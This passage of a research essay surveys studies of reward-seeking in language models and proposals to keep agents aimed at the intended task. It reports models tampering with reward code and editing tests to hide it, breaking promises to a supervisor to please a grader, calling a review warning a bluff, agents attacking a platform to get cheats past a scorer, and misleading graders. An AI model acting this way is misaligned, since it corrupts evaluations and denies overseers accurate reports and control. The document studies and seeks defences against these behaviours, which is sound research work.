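Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives an example from a version of o3 saved during training. The model had submitted private answers to a survey and then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it upgrades if the answers seemed too power-seeking. In its chain of thought, it wrote that "we must decide what to answer to board to maximize final reward".

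Turner gives four readings of remarks like this. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be imitating the AIs it has read about, which often talk about reward. It may want reward as a means to some other goal. Or it may value reward as an end in itself.

These readings imply different behavior when the user's request conflicts with what the grader (the process that scores the model's outputs) rewards. A model that uses the word loosely should still do what the user asked. An imitator's behavior should depend on how closely the situation resembles what it has read. A model that pursues reward as a means to another goal should stop once reward no longer serves that goal, while a model that values reward for itself should continue. We can't tell these cases apart from one remark. This version of o3 also used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably,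 so loose wording is hard to rule out.

OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked it during a part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities and preceded any safety training. Metagaming became more common as training went on, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test where the model could falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same.

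More talk about reward didn't always come with worse behavior. In the survey test, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it began. The effects of later training also varied by test. In the record-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the released model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

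### From flattery to tampering

In 2024, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether small forms of gaming lead to tampering with the reward signal. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, first by agreeing with users' political views, then by flattery, and then by altering a checklist so that unfinished work counted as done. Finally, they gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, a situation it had never trained on.

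The model trained on the whole sequence changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of them, it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A comparison model not trained on the sequence never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner cites 8 cases in about 33,000, which is close to the 7 trials with altered tests but far below the paper's 45 trials with a changed reward function.

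Even a count of 45 is low enough to support his main point, since a model that had been rewarded for gaming almost never tampered with its reward function. But the experiment measured what the model did before any training on the final task. At a rate of 0.14%, a million training attempts would include about 1,400 cases of tampering, each earning a high reward. Reinforcement learning could then make tampering common, as it could with Turner's robot and its button.

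### Reward hacking in production training

Anthropic returned to the subject with more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code.

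*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) interprets results like this as a sign that models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. That may be part of the explanation, but helping a malicious user earns no obvious reward, so much of what Anthropic observed looks more like a general turn toward bad behavior than pursuit of a signal. By contrast, OpenAI found no malicious persona in the reasoning of the late version of o3 and no misaligned behavior on some of the same tests, though successful reward hacking had also stayed very rare in that stretch of training.

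Højmark and colleagues also summarize Anthropic's reports on its newer models. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers pushed Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell.

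The Fable 5 result resembles the maze experiment in which editing the "cheese" channels redirected the agent, except that the representation here is of the grader instead of an object in the world. It shows that thoughts about the grader can affect what a model does, but not that the model wants the grader's approval. A model could also think about the grader to work out what a vague instruction means, and it would lose reward if it couldn't work that out.

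### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closest to a direct test. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader favors a certain way of writing code and users favor the opposite, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks, with no mention in the prompt of a conflict between what the grader and users prefer.

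The documents give the grader and users conflicting preferences so that a model can't please both. This solves a problem that appeared in early trials. If a model reads only that the grader likes a certain style, it may adopt the style because it assumes users like it too. One model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership followed a preference stated in an invented European law, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law.

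The measure is a difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, other party prefers the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, other party prefers f)

R is the rate at which the model produces feature f, and logit R is ln[R/(1 − R)]. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the party each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

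Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same stretch of capabilities training that OpenAI had studied, using matters of taste such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader grew between the earliest and latest versions, whether the grader disagreed with users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented law. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, the models' tendency to side with one over the other changed much less, so the later versions had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

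In another task, the model needed a tool to finish some coding work, but could get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, it broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The belief about the grader therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and by about 2 in the early one.

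The 9% figure may be more informative for this dispute than the 87%. In the 87% condition, breaking the promise both finished the task and earned what the model thought was the reward, so both motives favored breaking it. In the reversed condition, the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the work done, and 91% of the time it kept its promise and gave up the task. That is close to choosing reward over task completion, but honesty could also explain some of it. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made promise-keeping more salient in general, and even the early version of the model kept its promise 76% of the time in this condition.

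Memory also complicates the results. In their written reasoning, the o3 versions recalled the grader's preferences far more often than any other party's, and later versions generally recalled the documents more. A model that remembers only one party's preference will follow that party even if it would not otherwise favor it. The researchers tested this and several other explanations and concluded that none accounted for the trend. But the dispute is partly about what a model thinks about while it works. If reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, as Turner argues, then training can build a habit of pleasing the grader in a model that often thinks about the grader.

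The result was different in a simpler version of the experiment, where the researchers stated each party's preference in the prompt. Both versions of o3 favored the grader, but the late version didn't consistently favor it more. When the statement was in the user's message, the gap between grader and leadership was 50 percentage points for the early version and 48 for the late one. The gap between grader and user was 56 and 69 points, respectively. When the statement was in other parts of the prompt, the early version had the larger gaps.

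Højmark and colleagues think the late version suspected a test and behaved less straightforwardly. A result from GPT-5.5 makes this plausible. Adding one line that encouraged the model to think about the purpose of the task changed its lean toward the grader, of 19 and 40 points, into a slight lean away from it. But part of the reason for trusting the documents over the prompts is that the documents produced the rising trend the researchers expected. They acknowledge that they would expect the behavior they saw with the prompts whether or not reward-seeking had grown.

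Training that rewarded cheating had a clearer effect. Redwood Research supplied two models trained this way. One was the reward-hacking version of gpt-oss-120b mentioned earlier, whose average shift toward the grader was 86%. In the other, a version of Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently noticed that Kimi took up reward-seeking more slowly, so the measure at least matches the trainers' impressions.

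### An odd number for reward

In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the instructions asked o3 for an even number, but a hint elsewhere in the prompt indicated that an odd number would earn the reward. A version from late in capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early version or the released o3. It did so even when the reward field had different names, and it even decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read.

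The model still sometimes used the hint after being told that doing so would be misaligned. It also sometimes used the hint after being warned that people would review its reasoning whenever it did. In some cases the model concluded that the warning was a bluff.

One commenter argued that only something close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker would cheat this openly. A reply pointed out that developers deploy models that misbehave to this degree, so an influence-seeker or a schemer might expect to lose nothing by cheating. The reply added that the model often persuaded itself that the hint was intended or that no one would check. This distrust also weakens the experiment as a version of Redwood's honest test.

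Redwood Research writes that some current models show signs of variants of reward-seeking, a category that includes a general drive to score well or to avoid oversight. It also expects that evidence like this will make it easier to tell that a model is misaligned than to tell what its goals are. One possibility it lists is an AI that sees itself as a helpful assistant but has learned to assume that users want whatever earns reward. That AI would usually act like a reward-seeker, but it might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else. In the number task, explicit instructions not to use the hint should have convinced it, so this account probably doesn't explain every odd number.

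### Agents that wanted to understand their scorer

Reports from real use are less controlled. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, looked partly at why they did it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it found that the agents wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

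An agent could have this motive under either hypothesis. An agent that wants to complete its task may need to find out what counts as completion, like Cohen's game-player who studies the score to learn the goal, and an agent that wants a high score needs the same information. A summary by Greenblatt (2026) describes days of work on getting the scorer to accept cheats, which favors the explanation that the agent wants a high score. An agent that knows its result is a cheat presumably also knows that it hasn't done what the designers wanted.

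But this was an evaluation, so the score may not have been a training reward, and the agents may have wanted to pass for some further reason. The finding is also reconstructed from transcripts, and Noze reports that 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' recorded reasoning is a less reliable guide to their motives.

### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. Pretrained models learn a stereotype that smart AIs always want reward, and a model that sees itself as a smart AI may pursue reward too. Models also learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, which is why he withdrew his argument based on the order of learning. He has also found that developers can steer a language model's priorities more easily than he expected, so they could make it prioritize reward if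 they wanted to, perhaps just by telling it to.

His remaining prediction is that reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously. The ease of making one on purpose has little bearing on that, so only the stereotype and the early knowledge of reward count against it. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to meet three conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without task completion and task completion without more reward, the system chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse kinds of task.
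- The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning. Instructions to maximize reward, or training on examples of doing so, would disqualify it.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

No published result appears to meet all three. The table compares the main candidates, and its judgments are inferences from the experiments described above.

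| Result | Chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time | Comes from standard reinforcement learning | Acts on the signal itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering experiment, 2024 | No, about 0.14% of trials | Doubtful, since earlier stages rewarded gaming by design | Yes, in those trials |
| Late o3, promise task | Possibly, but on one task and with honesty as a rival explanation | Largely, though the belief about the grader was planted | No |
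| Late o3, number task | Unclear, since the reward hint conflicts with an instruction in a single toy task | Yes | No |
| Reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b | Not tested | Yes, on tasks whose tests it could edit | Yes, if the edited tests determine its reward |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | No controlled choice | Unknown | Arguably, by trying to get cheats past the scorer |

The reward-hacking gpt-oss-120b may come close to showing that a language model pursues the reward signal, but the evidence lacks a test of whether it prefers reward to solving the problem. Redwood trained it on coding problems and rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and it learned to edit the test files. This could be just a habit, but a habit would be enough under Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. To test the model's preference, researchers would have to give it tasks where editing the tests raises the score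 but solves nothing, and where a real solution earns no extra reward. They would also need tasks other than coding, since a habit of editing test files might not carry over to writing reports or running a shop.

Turner's second, stricter prediction is that even if someone meets the three conditions, reinforcement learning alone won't be the cause of the behavior. Researchers could refute this by repeating the result with a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, showing that the result survives the removal of stereotypes about badly behaved AIs, or tracing it convincingly to the dynamics of training. This prediction is closer to the original question about priors, because a model that pursues reward in imitation of AIs it has read about is weak evidence of which explanation a learner would favor without having read about them. None of the experiments on o3 or gpt-oss-120b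 included such a control.

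## Whether training can push an agent toward the world-state hypothesis

Designers can try to choose the data, the tasks or the prior so that the agent favors the world-state hypothesis, even if ordinary training would lead it to favor another.

### Breaking the channel on purpose

In the Hear This Idea interview, a host suggests holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that the difficulty is how to tell it. He imagines a button that the designers press to mark a reward as wrong. The world-state hypothesis is still that reward is the number on the box, but the signal hypothesis has to become longer: "the number the camera sees, as long as nobody is pressing the button". Cohen suggests that designers might repeat such moves until the agent never considered the signal hypothesis. He leaves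 open whether this would work and says he would like others to look into it.

If a button press only makes the agent delete the voided reward from its record, that step counts neither for nor against any hypothesis, and "the number the camera sees" still fits all the remaining rewards. The signal hypothesis needs an exception only if a press means that the number the agent received was false.

Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally long, and the designers stage ten kinds of interference, such as covering the camera, swapping the cable and editing a memory cell. If the signal hypothesis had to describe each kind separately, at 35 bits apiece, it would grow by 350 bits, and the prior odds against it would be about 10^105 to 1.

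But the agent doesn't have to list the exceptions, because all the false rewards carry the same mark. "The last recorded number without a void mark" covers all ten kinds of interference and would cover a thousand more. The mark has to reach the agent to have any effect, so the agent already has a way to refer to it. The extra clause might therefore add only 8 bits, which would make the odds 256 to 1. In the earlier example with the card, an agent facing those odds should run the test if it expects more than 64 further steps. This objection is an inference and doesn't come from the interview, although Cohen's revised signal hypothesis already mentions the button and not the paper.

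The designers could make the clause longer by using many different marks. However, the agent's program has to respond to every mark by not counting the reward, so "a number that counts" is again a short description, and a true one. An agent that held up a card while nobody was watching would find that its reward depended on the card. It would then have a reason to keep people away from both the button and the camera.

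### Changing the channel from task to task

Designers could instead deliver reward by a different route in each task, such as a camera, a keyboard or a microphone, so that only the world state stays the same. If there were 20 routes and each took 30 bits to locate, a signal hypothesis that listed them all would need 600 bits. But as with the void marks, an agent that receives its reward as an input could use the shorter hypothesis "whatever arrives at my reward input". The designers can't vary that input, because the agent's program has to read the reward from somewhere.

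The method looks better for a policy learner that never receives its reward as an input. Suppose a diamond is present every time a robot earns reward, along with one of 20 lamps that report the diamond. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, if all the cues are equally noticeable, the diamond's associative strength grows on every trial and each lamp's grows on only one trial in 20. The diamond ends up at about 0.95 and each lamp at about 0.05. With a single lamp, the diamond and the lamp would each end up at 0.5. The CoinRun agents mostly stopped ignoring the coin once its position varied in 2% of levels, which suggests that real networks can respond to this kind of variety.

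Varying the tasks removes only the cues that designers think to vary. If people judge the result in every task, reward on all 20 routes still depends on what the judge believes, and the agent could earn it with a convincing fake diamond.

### Training in a small world

Designers could first train an agent in a small artificial world, like that of Cohen's chess player, so that it has a goal before it learns that cameras exist. For a Bayesian agent, this advantage would disappear once its work required a model of Earth. A policy learner might keep the habits it formed in the small world, for the reasons Turner gives.

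Keeping the agent ignorant may also be harder than it seems. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter point out in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) that a sufficiently advanced agent in a sealed room would infer that an outside world exists, even without observing it. In their setup, the operator leaves and returns between episodes, so what happens outside affects what the agent sees next.

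### A penalty on memory

The agent in that room is BoMAI, which has a preference between hypotheses built into its prior. An operator reads what BoMAI writes and types back observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI plans only for rewards in the current episode. Nothing it causes outside can change those rewards, because the operator gives them before the door opens.

BoMAI might instead suspect that its real reward is whatever a certain memory cell in the computer holds, even after the operator has left. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the memory-cell model fits BoMAI's experience as well as the model in which reward is what the operator gives.

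Cohen and colleagues try to make the second model win by charging for memory. Each world model is a program with two phases. While an episode is running, the program can use only ℓ cells of working memory, but between episodes its memory is unlimited. The prior weight of a model ν then includes a penalty for ℓ:

w(ν) ∝ β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which reward comes from the operator can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. A model in which reward depends on later events outside has to work out those events before it can output the reward, which should take more cells. Suppose, with invented figures, that the room takes 1,000 cells and the suspicious model takes 1,200. With β = 1/2, the extra 200 cells put the suspicious model 200 bits behind, and with β = 1/16 they put it 800 bits behind.

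The paper's safety theorem is about "benign" models, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. The proof first shows that BoMAI's favored model eventually predicts accurately. It then shows that a harsh enough penalty makes it likely that this model eventually uses no more memory than a perfectly accurate model needs. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that.

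The evidence for this assumption is modest. Cohen and colleagues found that memory use grew with the size of the environment among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a set of test environments. BoMAI would need far too much computation to run. The penalty also applies to useful memory. With β = 1/16, the 1,000-cell model of the room starts with a penalty 4,000 bits larger than that of a model with no working memory, so BoMAI might need a lot of evidence before it predicted well.

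More importantly for the choice between μ_dist and μ_prox, the penalty excludes only some versions of the signal hypothesis. "The number the operator types" and "how good the answer really is" can both describe events inside the room, so both can be benign. The paper concedes that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognize it. The theorem therefore allows BoMAI to pursue a signal that it can't improve by acting on the outside world.

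### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Tampering often earns reward because the action that corrupts the feedback is also credited with that feedback. The 2020 paper on decoupled approval, which used REALab's movable blocks, separates these two roles. The agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, drawn independently from the same policy. Training then adjusts the probability of the action the agent asked about.

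Suppose the robot works 90% of the time and tampers 10%. The designers' approval is 0.6 for work and 0 for tampering, but whenever the robot tampers, the feedback reads 1. Ordinary training credits tampering with 1 and work with 0.6, so the robot learns to tamper more often. With decoupled feedback, questions about work get an average of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, and questions about tampering get 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Tampering raises both averages, but the average for work is still higher.

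The 2020 paper proves that the method gives the right incentives for a natural class of corruptions, and reports that it also works in a 3D simulation where agents can tamper. A corruption outside that class could defeat it. For example, if tampering produced a 1 for questions about tampering and a 0 for questions about work, training would favor tampering once the robot was already tampering more than 37.5% of the time. The method also requires designers to judge an action without seeing its results, which is difficult when the action is one step in a long plan.

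Decoupling changes what training reinforces, but it doesn't determine what the agent believes about its reward. Cohen's model-based agent could still conclude that the recorded approval determines its reward.

### Looking for what the model knows

If an agent has an accurate model of the world, its designers might be able to base its reward on what that model represents as true instead of on sensor readings. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center posed the problem of extracting that information, which it called "eliciting latent knowledge". In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. A network that predicts the camera's images may represent the theft even though the image looks normal. Designers could train a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions using the first network's internal activity.

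People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. On these cases, a reporter that reports what is in the vault gives the same answers as one that reports what a person watching the camera would think. The reporter therefore has the same ambiguity as the magic box. The first reporter has to translate the network's concepts into human ones, while the second needs a model of a human observer. If the network already models people well, the second may be simpler.

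Measurement-tampering detection is a narrower version of the problem. Designers use several sensors and have some examples they know are free of tampering. They examine the network's internals to find cases where all the sensors report success for an unusual reason. If each of three sensors independently gives a false positive 1% of the time, all three will do so together only once in a million cases, so when all three report success, the cause is usually either real success or something that caused all three to be wrong.

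In 2023, Redwood Research built text datasets for detecting measurement tampering. Its methods beat simple baselines on most of them but could still be much better. Even a good detector may stop working if designers use its output as reward, because the output is then one more signal, and training will favor any behavior that the detector wrongly scores highly.

### Asking for the cheating during training

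For language models, developers can change the instructions to match a faulty signal instead of repairing the signal. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen-2-7B on coding solutions that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added a request to each training prompt for code that would work on the visible test and fail on most other inputs, then left out the request when they evaluated the model.

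The model then wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than one trained on the same examples without the request. With two of the four requests tested, it did better than the original model, although every training example was a cheat. Adding instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

One way to understand this is through Bayes' rule, though Wichers and colleagues don't put it in these terms. Suppose a model that does what users want would hard-code an answer 1% of the time without being asked, and a model that pursues test scores would do so 90% of the time. Each cheat in the training data then favors the second kind of model by 90 to 1. If the prompt asks for the cheat, both kinds would produce it about 90% of the time, so the example favors neither. On this account, inoculation removes evidence for the signal hypothesis without adding any for the world-state hypothesis.

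In another experiment, reviews that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance always had high ratings in the training data, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. This resembles the problem of two cues that agree in training. Telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false cue.

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. When the training data taught a model to agree with users about math, Wichers and colleagues found that changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective. Instructions that more strongly produced the bad behavior before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. This pattern did not hold for Qwen-2-7B, which didn't cheat in response to any of the instructions before training.

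*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper by Tan and colleagues with the same main title, used the more general instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". For three datasets, this almost completely prevented emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data causes broad misbehavior. In a comment on a forum post about inoculation prompting, a member of one of the projects said the original theory was that the model stays obedient because the prompt asks for what training reinforces. The commenter now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating persona.

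### Follow-ups from 2026

Inoculation can also work in reinforcement learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that the model could cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. Models whose training prompts described the cheating as acceptable cheated too, but behaved about as well in these scenarios as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

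In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and hardly at all without it. The models had still learned to cheat, but only after that prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show why this could be a problem. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When they later used the same prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own responses and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

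In another of their experiments, the training data led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question used a particular format. The inoculation prompt asked it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. With no system prompt, models trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time, while most inoculated models rarely or never did. When given the inoculation prompt, those inoculated models did so almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behavior back at substantial rates.

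Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may not depend on what the prompt says. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that an irrelevant fixed sentence, such as a fact about Venus, can sometimes keep learned behavior from appearing once the sentence is removed, because the model learns to behave that way only when the sentence is present. Using thousands of rephrased versions of an inoculation prompt weakened this link between prompt and behavior, but often brought back the bad behavior along with the good. This gives some support to varying the reward channel, because the models relied less on a cue when its wording kept changing.

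On the other hand, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that inoculation helped more than placebo prompts. In three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. The prompt's content therefore seems to matter, by an amount that varies between setups.

Suppressing one behavior also doesn't ensure that the model learns the intended one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a version of the math task rebuilt to rule out shortcuts. Inoculated models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer. The Bayesian account would predict this, since removing the evidence for flattery teaches the model nothing about correcting people.

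*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labeling training examples by how strong their evaluation is. The model is supposed to learn how behavior changes as evaluation improves, then apply that pattern to still stronger evaluation. The evidence so far comes from two intentionally small experiments.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance, so that developers wouldn't have to control the prompts in later training. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a way to find and fix faults. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that weren't trained on the documents. Documents that linked cheating to new ethical opinions did shape the model as intended, so Jose and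 Stastny suspect that adding an association is easier than overriding one. A model's stated beliefs about its reward may therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change it.

### Honest answers that taught cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reverses the procedure. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong, with a prompt encouraging it to pass the tests even by special-casing its code. It special-cased its code 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and checked many by hand. They trained the model on these solutions without the encouraging prompt.

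The trained model cheated significantly more than the original on new problems of the same kind. Cheating fell when the experimenters kept the encouraging prompt during training. The likely cause is that training without the prompt, on the reasoning that came with the honest answers, taught the model to think about the tests even when nobody had mentioned them. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong.

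The same 146 solutions increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. All three models still cheated more than they would have after training with the prompt left in. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on hidden similarities between a model and its own outputs. Training on the answers alone would have shown more directly whether the reasoning was responsible, but the experimenters didn't do this. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version also points out that the experimenters filtered out cheating only in training, so training and testing weren't quite identical.

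Turner mentored the project and suggested that perfect labels might not be enough. He sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One commenter replied that the result supports a weaker claim, that training a model on a line of written reasoning makes it reason that way more often. The update could still strengthen a different internal computation from the one that originally produced the words.

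Either way, the result limits what designers can achieve by making the signal accurate, because training on entirely honest answers can still strengthen a language model's habit of thinking about the tests. Developers may need to select for how a model reasons as well as what it produces, but selecting on its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions.

The table compares the methods. Judgments without a named source are inferences.

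| Method | What it changes | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Void button | The length of the signal hypothesis | Cohen's argument only; a single clause may cancel most of the gain |
| Varied reward channels | Which cues are present every time | Indirect, from games with varied goals and from rephrased prompts |
| Small simulated worlds | Whether the agent can describe the channel cheaply | Cohen's chess argument; a Bayesian agent loses the advantage when it models the real world |
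| Memory penalty | The prior over world models | A proof by Cohen and colleagues that depends on an assumption about memory; no working system |
| Decoupled feedback | Which actions get credit for corrupted feedback | A proof for some kinds of tampering, and tests in simulation |
| Eliciting latent knowledge and tampering detection | What the designers are able to reward | Partial success on text datasets; the general problem is open |
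| Inoculation prompting | What a rewarded cheat teaches the model | Experiments by Wichers and colleagues and Jose and Stastny; Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts could bring the bad behavior back |
| Documents that approve of cheating | What the model says about cheating | None; misalignment increased in the test by Jose and Stastny |
| Selecting for honest reasoning | Which thoughts training strengthens | Suggested by *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, which did not test it |

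The void button would be fairly easy to try on a language model that gets several attempts at each coding problem and sees its score after each one. Some problems would have deliberately wrong tests. One group of models would see a notice that the score on those problems was void, and a control group would never see those problems. After training, researchers would give both groups wrong tests in two settings, one where a notice could appear and one where the model knew nobody was checking. If voiding works as Cohen hoped, the first group should write correct programs in both settings. If those models have learned to pursue scores that nobody voids, they should write correct programs only where a notice could appear.

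## What happens to each hypothesis when the agent's world model changes

Even if designers get an agent to favor the world-state hypothesis, the agent has to state that hypothesis in terms of its world model, which it may replace as it learns. Suppose its reward has always tracked the amount of diamond in a room. Its model describes matter as atoms with definite positions, and it defines diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others in a repeating pattern. If the agent then learns quantum physics and adopts a model built on a wavefunction, atoms are no longer basic objects in its model, and it no longer has a definition of diamond.

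A model's ontology is the set of basic objects and properties it uses to describe the world. If an agent's goal is defined in terms of one ontology, the goal may become undefined when the agent switches to another. Peter de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms.

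Cohen's model-based agent can recover by going back over its past rewards and looking for a new rule that fits them. But those rewards fit both hypotheses equally well, so the agent's choice depends on the lengths of the new rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that "diamond" took 10 bits to specify in the old model and the reward signal took 40, so the world-state hypothesis was 30 bits ahead. If diamond takes 150 bits in the new model and the signal still takes 40, the signal hypothesis is 110 bits ahead. Evidence about physics alone would have changed which explanation of its reward the agent favors. This can happen only if the new model has no ready-made concept of diamond but still has a short description of the signal.

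### Matching new states to old ones

De Blanc proposes translating the goal into the new model. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

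The translation is a map, φ, from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so that a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states o that it might correspond to:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U₀(o)

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. Good maps let the agent use either model to simulate the other. It should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get what the new model predicts directly. The sensor readings should match too. A computer search picks the two maps that minimize the total mismatch:

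Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. The best map matched the two squares at each end of the new corridor with the two at the same end of the old one. It matched the new middle square with the second old square with probability 0.503 and with the third with probability 0.496. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, which is what most people would expect.

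If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the five new squares would have values of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would give about half credit for standing in the middle, although its old goal gave no partial credit. The map's predictions are also poor there. Stepping right from the middle always takes the agent to the fourth square, but multiplying out de Blanc's matrices shows that the translated prediction gives that square a probability of only 36% and the right end about 50%.

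The search also found several different solutions that no small change could improve. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs, so another run could have given the agent a somewhat different goal. He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models, which would include any quantum model of a room.

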